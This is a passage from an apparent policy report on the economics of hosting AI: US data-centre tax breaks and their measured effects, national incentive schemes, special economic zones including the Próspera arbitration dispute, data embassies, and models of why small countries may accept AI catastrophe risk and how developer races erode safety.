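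The Georgia and Texas figures come from The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia’s sales tax breaks for data centers tally more than $2.5 billion* (2026). A state senator gave the Virginia forecast to Mountain Media News, and Bloomberg Government reported what the exemption cost in 2025. The Ohio figures come from Good Jobs First, a watchdog group that opposes these tax breaks, as reprinted by AutoInformed. In April 2025, the group had counted losses of about $3.1 billion a year across ten states, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Losses From Data Center Tax Breaks Top $3 Billion Annually* (2025). The later figures for the four states in the table add up to more than twice that, although they cover different years and Georgia's is a projection. The national total is unknown because 14 states don't publish their losses, according to States Newsroom's *Many states don’t report losses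 from data center tax breaks, study says* (2026).

These overruns happened largely because far more data centres came, and bought more expensive equipment, than anyone had expected. They don't prove that the states overpaid for each data centre, which depends on how many would have come anyway.

### What a data centre does to the local economy

Studies of American counties find that data centres create some jobs and raise some prices. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) covers growth from 1995 to 2020. It uses older features of each county, such as how close it was to long-distance fibre-optic lines, to predict where data centres would expand, which helps separate their effect from growth already under way. Employment and the number of businesses rose and stayed higher. The effect on construction was strongest early on. House prices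 and water use also rose, and electricity prices followed later. The data end before the current AI boom, and sites were much smaller then.

Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng of Georgia Tech also found gains. According to Hong's account, employment rose by about 3.5 percent after a data centre opened, wages by 5 percent and household income by 2 percent, while electricity prices rose by about 5 percent. The Athens Independent's *Why better‑off cities and towns see more benefits from data centers* reports that cities and better-off towns gained more than rural areas, and that counties that attracted several data centres within five years gained more than those with one. This suggests that a remote host with one site would be at the low end of these gains.

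In Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*, Dany Bahar and Greg Wright found new jobs, but fewer than the industry claims, and no effect on wages. According to their work, as quoted by Straight Arrow News, estimates that ignore how fast a county was already growing overstate the effect by a factor of three. Bahar and Wright have since revised their results for employment, wages and home prices as their sample grew, so the exact numbers may change again.

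Most of the jobs are also temporary. Virginia's legislative auditors found in 2024 that most of the industry's jobs there were in construction. In fiscal 2025 data centre companies reported $48.6 billion of investment in Virginia and 1,610 net new jobs, according to Mountain Media News' *Workers, Speaker Scott criticize plan to axe data center tax exemption*. The state's tax exemption for data centres cost it $1.6 billion that year, about $1 million for each new job. That figure somewhat overstates the cost per job, because the exemption also covers replacement equipment at older sites, but it is more than nine times what the average firm in Slattery's data received per promised job.

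Higher power prices can spread well beyond the host county. In the grid region that serves 65 million people in 13 eastern and midwestern states, the cost of securing enough power supply rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in one year, and data centres accounted for nearly two thirds of the increase, according to the trade magazine Site Selection. The data centres' share comes to about $125 per resident. A small country with an isolated grid would have to spread any such increase over far fewer customers, unless it made the data centre pay for the new supply.

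### Whether the exemptions pay

Georgia has one of the more detailed public evaluations of a data centre tax exemption. The University of Georgia's Carl Vinson Institute of Government prepared it, and the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts summarises it in *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025). The institute estimates that the exemption brought in 30 percent of the state's data centres and the other 70 percent would exist without it. By that estimate, Georgia waived tax on more than three data centres for each one the exemption attracted.

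In fiscal 2025 Georgia gave up $474.2 million of state revenue through the exemption. The governor's budget office puts that year's cost above $1 billion, apparently because it also counts local taxes and a second exemption. The institute credits the exemption with 8,505 construction jobs and 1,641 jobs running the data centres. The activity the exemption attracted brought the state $41.5 million in tax. Even if every data centre in Georgia had come because of the exemption, the state would have collected only about $138 million, less than a third of what it gave up.

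Supporters can cite the same evaluation's finding that the exemption added about $1.26 billion to Georgia's economy that year, well over twice the $474 million in revenue forgone. But that isn't the state's net gain, because it includes wages for workers who might have found other jobs and leaves out what the state could have done with the forgone revenue.

They also argue that the revenue is collected elsewhere. Christopher Kimm, an executive at the data centre operator Equinix, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the exemption only moves tax from the state to local governments, which tax property. The institute's figures partly support this. A typical three-building complex in the Atlanta area, worth more than $2 billion, would owe $33.6 million in local property tax and pay $27.8 million after local tax breaks. At that rate, about 16 complexes that wouldn't otherwise exist would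 bring local governments as much as the state lost on balance in 2025. But local governments also lose sales tax, so they would need more than 16 to come out ahead.

The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, argues that these exemptions are not subsidies. It says states nearly always exempt business equipment from sales tax, so exempting servers is ordinary treatment. This practice makes economic sense, because taxing both the equipment and what a company makes with it taxes the same value twice. But a host that doesn't tax equipment needs another way to cover the public costs of a business that consists mostly of equipment.

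In June 2026 Virginia's legislature kept its tax exemption for data centres but added a tax on the electricity they use, which should raise about $600 million a year, according to WSLS's *Virginia lawmakers pass budget despite data center controversies* (2026). Taylor's *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive* (2026) reports that it is the first statewide tax of its kind in the United States. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, accused the state of breaking its commitments and warned that companies would prefer more stable states. Terry Kilgore, the Republican leader in the lower house, welcomed the decision to keep the exemption and told WVTF that Virginia had to keep its word to remain a good place for business.

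Virginia could make this change because so many data centres already operate there and can't easily leave. A small state that did the same to its first large site might not get a second. But at least 37 American states have some incentive for data centres, so the exemptions largely cancel each other out. If all the states ended their exemptions together, few data centres would leave the country.

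A national government may do a little better than Georgia from a tax break, because it collects taxes at every level rather than sharing them with a separate local treasury. A small country may do worse in other respects, because more of the spending goes on imports. On this evidence, a tax break is most likely to pay off if it decides where the project goes, if the site pays for its own power supply, and if the government caps the cost. Most American exemptions have no such cap, and Georgia's did not decide the location of 70 percent of its data centres.

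### What countries offered in 2025 and 2026

Several national governments introduced or changed incentives for data centres in these two years. The table compares four of them with Virginia and separates what companies have announced from what they have built.

| Place and offer | Date and status | Main conditions | Announced or approved | Built | Permanent jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India: 20-year tax break, to 2047 | Announced February 2026 | Revenue from overseas customers served from data centres in India | Google $15bn; Microsoft $17.5bn; Amazon $35bn for all its Indian operations | No figure | Hundreds per site |
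| Brazil: lower taxes on equipment (REDATA) | Signed into law 15 September 2026 | Equipment must qualify | Amazon $1.8bn to 2034; Microsoft $2.7bn over three years | Amazon more than $3.8bn since 2011, before the law | No figure |
| Thailand: eight or five years without corporate income tax | For applications from 1 July 2025 | Eight years only for efficient sites with local benefits | THB 746bn (about $23bn) approved in 2025 | No figure | No figure |
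| Taiwan: tax incentives for private AI computing centres | Scheme introduced April 2026 | Private companies build, operate and own the centre | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Virginia: sales tax exemption, with a new electricity tax | Exemption since 2008, tax passed June 2026 | $150m invested and 50 well-paid jobs | No figure | $48.6bn reported in fiscal 2025 | 1,610 net new in fiscal 2025 |

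Large countries compete in this way as well as smaller ones. None of the four countries is a small state in the sense used here, and India and Brazil are among the world's largest economies. Among smaller economies, Uzbekistan offers tax exemptions and discounted electricity.

India's tax break can't explain much of the investment pledged in the table. Google announced its investment in October 2025 and Microsoft and Amazon announced theirs in December, all before the government presented its plan. Mint reports that companies had worried about how much of their worldwide revenue India might tax if they ran data centres there, and that the plan removes this uncertainty. The tax break may therefore matter more for future sites that serve customers abroad. Companies could build those sites almost anywhere, whereas they have reason to build in India to serve its 1.4 billion people even without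 a tax break.

Brazil's law likewise does more to remove a handicap than to undercut other countries. High import taxes had made large data centres more expensive there than elsewhere in the region. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *As Americans turn against data centers, Brazil offers tax breaks* that Christopher Torto, who runs the data centre company Ascenty, said Brazil had to change its tax law if it wanted to compete. Brazil's electricity also costs less than half what it does in the United States, a natural advantage that lowers the bid it needs to make. Microsoft made its $2.7 billion commitment in 2024, two years before the law.

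Thailand made its offer less generous for some investors. Until mid-2025 every data centre that won approval from its Board of Investment could get eight years without corporate income tax. Under the new rules, according to Mondaq, a site gets the full eight years only if it uses power and water efficiently and brings benefits such as training, research or work for local suppliers. Other sites get five. The tax saved can't exceed the amount invested, but at Thailand's ordinary rate of 20 percent, a company would need profits of five times its investment to reach that cap.

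Thailand tightened its terms in the middle of a boom, which a government in a pure race to the bottom wouldn't do. It may have felt able to because demand was already strong. Data centres made up 40 percent of the value of all projects that the Board of Investment approved in 2025, though some of those projects may never be built.

Taiwan's government uses tax relief to persuade private companies to build the AI computing centres it thinks the country needs, because it can't afford to build them itself (Chuang, 2026, *Taiwan eases investment rules for AI center infrastructure projects*). The government gives up future revenue instead of spending now, and the company owns the computers.

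### When one place turns data centres away

More than 100 local communities in the United States have imposed moratoriums on data centres, according to Site Selection, and state legislators filed more than 300 bills about data centres in the first six weeks of 2026. *Backlash Spurs Review of Data Center Tax Breaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that more than a dozen states were reconsidering their sales tax exemptions by March. Ohio's governor stopped accepting new applicants for the state's exemption.

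In the auction model, this resistance helps the governments that still want data centres win more projects with smaller subsidies, as long as new bidders don't replace those that withdraw. Suppose voters in A, the state that values the campus at $900 million, force it to withdraw. B now wins by offering just over $400 million, because it only has to outbid C. The project is worth about $300 million more to B than the subsidy, and the developer receives about $300 million less than A would have paid.

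The effect depends on where the developer looks next. James Mercer, who advises data centre companies, told Osmonbekov that the American backlash is pushing them towards whichever place can supply power first, more than out of the country. The next site may be in another American state. For a foreign site, the developer must also be able to get its chips there, and if the site is for inference, it must be within reach of the users.

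Carlos Barrera, chief executive of Atlas Renewable Energy, calls Latin America an attractive "release valve" for American capacity shortages. His company sells electricity and would benefit if he were right. Osmonbekov notes that local demand has driven much of the region's growth so far, and Brazil is ChatGPT's third-largest market by weekly users. The evidence that American resistance has already sent many projects abroad is therefore weak, but it could become stronger if the moratoriums spread from towns to whole states.

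Host countries may later face the same resistance. Brazil will need more transmission lines for large data centres, and its officials disagree about whether household bills will rise. In India, communities near planned sites fear losing water and electricity, and Google's project has drawn some of the strongest opposition. A country that attracts projects by being more welcoming than the United States may not stay that way for the 20 years its tax break lasts.

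### Courting the developer itself

Governments can also try to attract an AI company's offices, researchers or stock market listing. In April 2026 the Financial Times reported that the British government wanted Anthropic to expand in Britain, after the company clashed with the US Defense Department. The proposals ranged from a larger London office to a dual listing, which would put Anthropic's shares on a British stock exchange as well as another one. Officials planned to present them to the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, when he visited in late May, and the prime minister's office supported the effort, according to City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash*.

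The other press accounts are all based on that one report, which relied on unnamed people. *Britain woos Anthropic expansion after US defense clash, FT says* (The Manila Times, 2026) noted that neither Anthropic nor the responsible British department immediately answered Reuters' questions. None of the accounts mentions a tax break or subsidy, or suggests that Anthropic would move its headquarters.

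Anthropic appears to be growing in London. *Anthropic Plots Major London Expansion*, an unsigned article, describes a new office with room for 800 people, four times the company's staff there at the time. It quotes an Anthropic executive who cites British customers, institutions and AI talent as reasons. The office is in the same neighbourhood as Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which fits the theory that companies in clustered industries stay near one another. As with Georgia's data centres, it is unclear whether the government's approach made any difference, because Anthropic might have expanded for these reasons anyway.

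OpenAI has treated its British office and its British data centre as separate decisions. It announced a permanent London office for 544 staff, which it wants to make its largest research centre outside the United States. But it paused Stargate UK, its large data centre project there, citing energy costs and AI regulation, as Quinn reports for the technology news site DIGIT. Britain has AI researchers but lacks cheap power, so a small state with cheap power and few researchers would be better placed to compete with it for data centres than for research offices.

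Argentina is trying a different approach with its bill on AI-run companies, which would attract businesses by offering them a legal form. To attract an office like those in London, a host mostly needs to have people the company wants to hire, or make it easy for them to move there. In return it gets income tax from well-paid staff and a better chance that some will later start their own companies. An office of 800 researchers also uses very little electricity, so it avoids most of the local problems that have turned American towns against data centres.

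## Special economic zones as a model for hosting AI

A special economic zone is a bounded area where a state applies different tax, customs or business rules from those in the rest of the country. A zone can offer companies more than a tax break because it can change most of the rules they work under. Governments have used zones since the 1950s to attract factories, and several now offer similar arrangements to AI and technology companies.

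### How a zone works

A government that wants to let foreign manufacturers import parts duty-free can change the law only inside one fenced area, and only for goods that leave the country again. Local firms that make those parts would oppose a nationwide change, but they lose almost nothing from this limited one. The government can then see how the new rules work, and extend or drop them.

Zones can also reassure investors. A law alone is weak evidence of a government's intentions, because the next parliament can repeal it. A new port or power line is better evidence, because a government that expected to change its mind would be wasting its money.

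Zones also appeal to large countries because they allow a low tax rate for companies that can relocate, while everyone else's rate stays the same. A small country has less existing revenue to lose, so it can often offer the low rate nationwide.

### Shannon and Shenzhen

Shannon Airport, in the west of Ireland, depended on transatlantic flights that stopped there to refuel, but by the late 1950s new jets could cross the Atlantic without stopping. In 1959 the Irish government set up an industrial zone beside the airport. Companies there could import materials and export products without paying customs duty, and for many years they paid no tax on their export profits. A state development company built factories for them to rent. Ireland had protected its own manufacturers with high tariffs since the 1930s, and the zone let foreign exporters in without exposing those manufacturers to competition.

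Foreign manufacturers came to Shannon, and the development company built a new town for their workers. In 1975 Tony Ryan and his partners founded Guinness Peat Aviation there to lease aircraft to airlines, and Ireland is still a centre of that business. The zone's special tax rate, by then 10 percent, ended in 2005 under an agreement with the European Commission. Ireland's ordinary rate had already fallen to 12.5 percent, so the whole country offered nearly the same terms.

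Jiang Zemin, who later became China's president, visited Shannon in 1980 to study the zone. China opened its own first zones that year. The best known, Shenzhen, beside Hong Kong, offered foreign investors a 15 percent tax on profits, duty-free imports of equipment and materials, long leases on land and more freedom to hire and fire. China allowed little of this elsewhere in its planned economy.

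Hong Kong manufacturers moved much of their assembly work across the border. In 1987 Shenzhen auctioned the right to use a plot of land, which the constitution didn't allow until the national government amended it the next year. By then the government had also opened 14 coastal cities to foreign investment. Shenzhen grew from roughly 300,000 people to more than 17 million by 2020.

Few places have Shenzhen's advantages, though. Hong Kong supplied capital, managers and a port, and workers came from the rest of China. A small state can copy Shenzhen's tax rate and land leases, but not its location or its supply of workers.

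### What zones achieve on average

*The economic impact of Special Economic Zones* (Wang, 2013) compared Chinese municipalities that got a zone early with others that got one later, because governments tend to put zones in promising places. A zone raised foreign investment per resident by about a fifth. Wages rose by about 8 percent and the cost of living by about 5 percent, so workers gained on balance. Firms moving from other municipalities accounted for only part of the extra investment, but relocation was a bigger problem in the later zones, which also brought smaller benefits.

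*Economic reforms and industrial policy in a panel of Chinese cities* (Alder, Shao and Zilibotti, 2016) used data from 1988 to 2010 and found that a city's output was about 20 percent higher after it got a national-level zone, mostly because companies invested more in buildings and equipment. The result held in inland provinces, where the government had chosen cities by administrative rank rather than by their prospects.

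Estimates like these can count relocated activity twice. Suppose two cities each produce 100, and a zone in one of them draws 5 from the other. The city with the zone is now 10 ahead, but the two together still produce 200. Alder and colleagues therefore checked other cities and found that neighbours tended to gain as well. This suggests that the Chinese zones created new activity, although nobody can say how much of it would have come anyway as the whole country opened up.

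Results outside China are less impressive. *Toward Economically Dynamic Special Economic Zones in Emerging Countries* (Frick, Rodríguez-Pose and Wong, 2019) studied 346 zones in 22 countries. Because most zones don't publish comparable output figures, it used night-time light recorded by satellites instead. Few zones sustained their early growth or moved into more advanced technology. Larger zones did better, as did zones near big cities and existing industry, but more generous incentives made little consistent difference. Night-time light is a crude measure, and it would work especially badly for a data centre, which can use hundreds of megawatts inside a windowless building.

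Governments have kept building special economic zones. UNCTAD (2019), the United Nations body for trade and development, counted nearly 5,400 of them, up from 4,000 five years earlier, with more than 500 others in preparation. It attributed the increase partly to growing competition for international investment.

According to UNCTAD, most failures of special economic zones come from basic mistakes, such as a site far from workers and infrastructure, unreliable power, poor facilities or slow administration. A tax exemption can't make up for these problems, because a factory that keeps losing power has little profit to exempt. A full zone can still lose the government money if construction and subsidies cost too much, or if companies that already operate in the country move in, since the government then gives up revenue without gaining new activity.

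Competition can also produce too many zones. Local governments in China set up thousands of their own, and between 2003 and 2006 the national government cut the number from 6,866 to 1,568. It could do this because it had authority over all of them, which no government has over zones in different countries.

Like a tax cut, a new zone for data centres would probably relocate more computing than it creates while chips are scarce.

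### Why a promise may not be enough

A developer that builds in a zone relies on the host's promises for many years. Suppose it spends $10 billion on a site that earns $1.5 billion a year before tax for ten years. At a tax rate of 10 percent, it keeps $13.5 billion, a profit of $3.5 billion, ignoring interest. If the host raised the rate to 50 percent once the site was running, the developer would keep only $7.5 billion, less than it spent. It would still keep operating because closing the site would recover very little.

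This is a commitment problem, where a promise is hard to believe because the promiser will later gain by breaking it. If the developer thinks there is more than a 58 percent chance that the host will raise the tax, it expects to lose money and doesn't build. A 25 percent chance cuts its expected profit from $3.5 billion to $2 billion, and the host may have to offer a larger incentive package to make up the difference, even if it intends to keep its word.

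One solution is to let outside arbitrators order compensation if the host breaks its promise. But a government can use such a guarantee to bind its successors to terms voters never accepted.

### Próspera

ICSID's *Decision on Preliminary Objections Under Article 10.20.5 of CAFTA-DR* (2025), by a tribunal at the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, sets out much of the history of Honduras's highly autonomous zones. Congress passed a law to create them in 2011, and the Supreme Court struck it down in October 2012. That December Congress removed the four judges responsible, according to PeaceLink's *Torna l’offensiva per privatizzare intere porzioni del Paese*, an article on an Italian advocacy site that opposes the zones. In 2013 Congress passed a new version, which the court upheld.

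Honduras Próspera Inc., an American company, applied for a zone on the island of Roatán on 29 December 2017, and the national committee in charge of the zones certified it the same day. The company said it had secured rights to 188 acres. The zone's charter provided for tax incentives and separate police, prosecutors and prisons. Mondaq's *Arbitration In Próspera* explains that the zone law made binding arbitration the default for disputes over contracts and property. The company helped to found the arbitration centre that would hear these disputes.

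In March 2021 the company signed a legal stability agreement with the zone's technical secretary, an official appointed by the national committee. The agreement promised stable law and policy until January 2064 or, if Congress repealed the zone law, for ten years after the repeal. The two sides amended it on 18 November 2021, ten days before a national election won by Xiomara Castro, who had campaigned against the zones.

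Honduras's Congress repealed the zone law in April 2022, and in September 2024 the Supreme Court declared the whole framework unconstitutional. The judges were unanimous on that point but voted eight to seven to void the zones from their creation, according to El Heraldo's *La PGR espera que Próspera busque conciliación con el Estado de Honduras*. The retroactive ruling undermines even the ten-year transition. The investors argue in Próspera's *Claimants' Memorial on the Merits* (2025) that a "stacked" court made a highly flawed decision.

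#### The arbitration claim

The company had already filed a claim with ICSID in December 2022 for more than $10 billion, which The Intercept (2024) put at roughly a third of Honduras's annual output. The company has since reduced the claim to about $1.63 billion, and one arbitration lawyer expects a decision in 2028, according to El Heraldo's *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto* (2026).

Honduras first argued that the company should have gone through Honduran courts, but the tribunal rejected this. Honduras then asked for an early ruling on several other objections, including that the company never set up its zone in accordance with the zone law and that the country's essential security interests are at stake. In ICSID's *Procedural Order No 6* (2026), the tribunal decided to hear these objections together with the main case. Honduras also denies that the stability agreement binds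 the state.

Castro's government withdrew from the ICSID convention in August 2024, but existing claims continued. Economists called the withdrawal "a critical defence of Honduran democracy" in an open letter quoted by The Intercept. Castro's successor, Nasry Asfura, signed the convention again in March 2026. "This does not weaken the country; it strengthens it," he said at the ceremony, according to ICSID. Honduras was due to become a member again on 16 August 2026.

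#### Where the dispute stands

La Prensa's *El futuro de las Zedes sigue pendiente de una solución legal* reports that companies in the zone still operate, but without the legal regime that attracted them. On 21 September 2026 the attorney general's office filed a criminal complaint against two people linked to the zone, alleging treason and usurpation of public functions. The next day the company, which is not a party to that complaint, proposed talks and promised more than $1 billion in investment if a deal let it operate, according to El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026). The attorney general says he must enforce the court's ruling but is open to a settlement.

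So far the guarantee hasn't worked well for either side. The company has lost its legal regime and may wait until 2028 to learn whether it will get any money. Honduras ended the regime but still faces a large claim. The company's chief executive, Erick Brimen, says the zone had about 600 firms and 3,500 jobs at its peak. If the tribunal awarded the full $1.63 billion, that would be about $466,000 for each of those jobs. The tribunal could also award much less, or nothing. The constitutional lawyer Juan Carlos Barrientos told La Prensa that the claim has some basis, but that nobody expropriated the investors and they must prove what they lost.

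The way Honduras made its promise also weakened it. Congress passed the zone law after a court rejected a similar one, and an unelected official signed the stability agreement. At Shannon and Shenzhen, the special terms lasted mainly because successive governments wanted to keep them. A developer choosing a host might therefore better judge whether a deal will last by whether the opposition supports it than by the length of the guarantee.

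### Special regimes for AI and technology companies

Britain's AI Growth Zones, which the government announced in January 2025, change few laws, and companies inside them still follow ordinary British law on data and safety. The government looks for sites that can get at least 500 MW of power by 2030, and offers them faster planning decisions and help with grid connections. These measures address power and administration, two of the problems that UNCTAD blames for failed zones, but they can't solve every problem a site may have. OpenAI had named Cobalt Park, in the north-east England zone, as a possible site for Stargate UK before it paused the project.

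Euronews' *Uzbekistan bets on tax breaks and new rules* (2026) describes Uzbekistan's plan for a framework called Enterprise Uzbekistan, which should let foreign companies test new products and recruit specialists from abroad. The government was still finishing the rules in September 2026 and hoped to launch the framework in early 2027, so there are no results yet.

Ho Chi Minh City's new financial centre charges companies in favoured sectors no corporate tax until 2030 and 10 percent after that, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Ho Chi Minh City financial center offers zero corporate tax until 2030* (2026). It will have specialised courts, may use foreign judges, and will give priority to common-law principles where Vietnamese law permits. England and the United States use common law, so many foreign investors already know how its courts handle contracts. Companies will also be able to test technology-driven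 financial services under special rules in a regulatory sandbox. These rules are for finance rather than AI training, but a government could offer an AI company the same combination of low tax, familiar law and permission to experiment.

These offers only partly address the commitment problem. A foreign judge can enforce a contract without favouring the host, but still applies whatever law the host has passed. In Honduras, private arbitration inside the zone did not stop Congress from repealing the law that allowed the zone.

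#### Data embassies

Some governments offer to let foreign law apply to data stored in their territory. Estonia set the precedent in 2017, when it agreed with Luxembourg to keep copies of important government records in a data centre there, with protections similar to those of an embassy. Estonia wanted its government to keep working even if it lost control of its territory or computers.

Gulf states have begun applying this idea to foreign customers' data. A 2018 Bahraini decree allows the law of a foreign customer's own country to govern the data that customer stores in Bahraini data centres. Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, published in April 2025, would go further. It would let a foreign government run its own data centre in the kingdom under that government's law, or have an operator run one for it. Private customers could also use a Saudi provider while keeping their data under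 the law of an approved foreign country.

This would remove one reason not to build in the Gulf: customers may not trust the local authorities with their data. But the host can't cancel other countries' legal claims to that data. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, American courts can order companies under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control, wherever it is stored. A European ministry that rented space from an American operator in Riyadh might be safe from Saudi warrants but still exposed to American ones. The host also keeps physical control of the building and its electricity. Estonia can tolerate that risk because it has other copies of its records, but a developer halfway through a training run would find it much harder to replace the computers.

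Data embassies can also make AI harder to oversee. A host that promises not to look at a customer's data gives up one way of finding out what an AI system on its territory is doing. The foreign state whose law applies has the authority to ask but may have no inspectors there. Unless the two governments agree on who checks the system, it might go unchecked.

### What carries over to AI

The practical side of special economic zones carries over well to hosting AI. A government can prepare one site with power, water and permits much faster than it can reform its whole electricity system, and developers care a lot about speed. If the government pays for the grid connection in advance, it also has money at stake, which makes its promise more believable. But it may build for a customer who never comes. A state could reduce this risk by asking the developer to pay a deposit or commit to buying the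 power.

The wider economic benefits of special economic zones carry over less well to AI hosting. Factories in the successful zones employed and trained large numbers of people, some of whom later used their skills elsewhere. A data centre has few permanent staff, so it could easily remain isolated from the rest of the economy. Robot factories, which appear in some scenarios of AI-driven growth, would resemble the old zones more closely, at least in how much land and material they used.

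The comparison fails most seriously on experimentation. Bad rules in a factory zone do mostly local damage, such as low wages or a polluted river, and other countries can inspect or refuse the zone's products at customs. An AI model that runs in a zone can reach users around the world in under a second. If the host lets a developer skip a safety test, the experiment includes everyone who can use the model, and most of them have no vote in the host country.

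A government that hosts AI in a special zone may not be able to end the experiment. China could have closed the Shenzhen zone and kept its old rules everywhere else, but shutting down a data centre doesn't remove a model that the developer has already copied to another country.

Some AI experiments can still be local. A government could let hospitals in one city try a diagnostic system if the developer offers it only to those hospitals and the patients agree. A sandbox can work here because its rules can limit who uses the service. Local experiments don't work for rules on training, because a model trained under weak rules keeps any dangerous abilities wherever it later runs.

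Long guarantees are also poorly suited to AI. Honduras promised stable law until 2064, and a similar promise to an AI developer might require the host to pay compensation for safety rules that nobody could have foreseen needing when it signed. The developer doesn't need such a long guarantee, because some AI equipment needs replacing after about three years, and a host that breaks its word soon loses the next round of investment. A ten-year guarantee on taxes and electricity prices would cover about three generations of such equipment, and the host could keep the right to change its safety rules at any time.

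## Why a small country may accept more risk from AI

Hosting AI development brings a country tax revenue, wages and investment, but most victims of a disaster caused by the AI may live elsewhere. A government that counts only its own residents' losses will therefore accept some projects that do the world more harm than good. A small country has more reason to accept them than a large one, because fewer of the possible victims live there.

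### The decision rule

Suppose a developer wants to train a powerful model under looser safety rules than most countries allow. A government that cares only about its own people gains by hosting the project if

B > σ × Δp × D

Here B is the benefit to the country, Δp is how much hosting raises the probability of a disaster, and D is the loss the disaster would cause worldwide. The country's harm share, σ, is the part of the total expected harm that falls on its own people.

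Suppose hosting a powerful AI would bring a country a benefit of $5 billion but add 0.2 percentage points to the probability of a disaster that would cost $100 trillion, somewhat less than the world produces in a year. The expected worldwide harm is then $200 billion, 40 times the benefit. A country that bears 0.1 percent of this harm expects to lose $0.2 billion, for a net gain of $4.8 billion, so it agrees to host, while a country that bears 25 percent expects to lose $50 billion and refuses.

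The large country can also make a choice that is bad for the world. If nobody else gains from the project, the world loses whenever the expected harm is above $5 billion. But the country that bears 25 percent of the harm accepts the project until the expected harm reaches $20 billion, and the country that bears 0.1 percent accepts it until the expected harm reaches $5 trillion.

These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure Δp reliably for a real project. The rule can show which countries would accept a given danger, but not how dangerous hosting is. Ship registries raise a similar problem, since a country can register ships whose accidents happen far from its own coast.

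### The same risk for a larger reward

If a disaster would hurt everyone in the world equally, a country's share of the harm is its share of the world's population. An expected harm of $200 billion then comes to $25 for each of the world's 8 billion people. A benefit of $5 billion is worth $625 per person in a country of 8 million, but only $2.50 per person in a country of 2 billion. The small country accepts the risk because it divides the same benefit among fewer people, although each of them faces the same danger as everyone else.

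The result also holds for a disaster that would kill everyone. Suppose hosting pays a country $5 billion but adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of such a disaster, and each person would accept that extra risk for $1,000. A country of one million could offer each resident $5,000 and would agree to host, while a country of 100 million could offer only $50 each and would refuse.

This argument depends on the benefit being a fixed sum, as the tax from one data centre roughly is. If hosting raised every resident's income by the same amount in any country, a country's size would not affect the decision. A small country may also have too little electricity for a large site, but a smaller site may add less risk. If the benefit and the added risk shrink in proportion, the decision stays the same.

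The calculation also assumes that the government shares the benefit equally. If most of it goes to a few landowners or officials, most residents take on the risk for almost nothing.

### "Someone else will host it"

Δp is the difference between the probability of disaster if a country hosts the project and the probability if it refuses. If the developer would simply build the same thing elsewhere, refusing prevents very little. In the example, the expected harm that hosting causes becomes

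(1 − q × r) × $200 billion

where q is the probability that another country hosts the project instead, and r is how dangerous it would be there compared with here.

If another country is 95 percent likely to host an equally dangerous project if the first refuses, the expected harm added by accepting falls from $200 billion to $10 billion. A country that bears 25 percent of that harm expects to lose $2.5 billion, so even this country accepts the project. The argument is fairly plausible for data centres while chips are scarce.

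But the argument fails if the other country would make the project safer. If that country's safety tests would halve the danger, the harm from hosting is $105 billion. For the country with the 25 percent share, the expected loss is about $26 billion, so it should refuse even though another country will almost certainly host.

A government can also be wrong to think that refusing a site would change nothing because another country would host it. The site in the other country might open later, which would give safety researchers more time. Or the government's own site may add to the world's AI capability instead of replacing a site elsewhere. And if other governments loosen their rules in response, hosting does more harm than the project alone would.

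The belief that another country will accept can also be self-fulfilling. Imagine four countries that each bear 25 percent of the harm. If each trusts the others to refuse, all four refuse, because accepting would gain a country $5 billion but cost it $50 billion in harm. If each is sure that another will accept, each would rather accept and gain the $5 billion itself, because it expects the harm to happen anyway.

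If a small country is willing to host the project, the large countries will find it much harder to stop the project by refusing it. Because the small country would bear only 0.1 percent of the harm, it accepts the project regardless of what the other four countries do. If it also has the electricity and the chips, the large countries are right that refusing achieves little, and they may as well compete for the project.

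*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that even governments that try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. When many countries could host a powerful AI, the one that most underestimates the danger is among the most likely to accept it, which is another form of the winner's curse.

### How developers race

The best-known model of an AI race is about developers rather than governments. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

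Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival builds a working AI. Here *e* is the level of enmity between teams, from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

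In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But with *n* teams it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and the lower safety then adds a risk of ε. The gain and the cost balance at

s = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams make the race more dangerous because each is less likely to win, so it is less likely to suffer from its own lack of caution.

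The table gives the probability of disaster from the paper's formulas when enmity is 1 and μ is 2. A μ of 2 means that the gap between the best and worst possible teams counts twice as much as dropping all precautions.

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race can become more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind takes risks to stay ahead.

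Extra teams can lower the risk of disaster instead of raising it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 5, increasing the number of teams from two to five cuts the probability of disaster from 3 percent to 1.3 percent. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

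Later work casts doubt on the result about information. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) reports that in a 2022 model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, revealing capabilities usually makes a race safer, unless rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees victory. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) adds a realistic delay before developers see their rivals' new systems.

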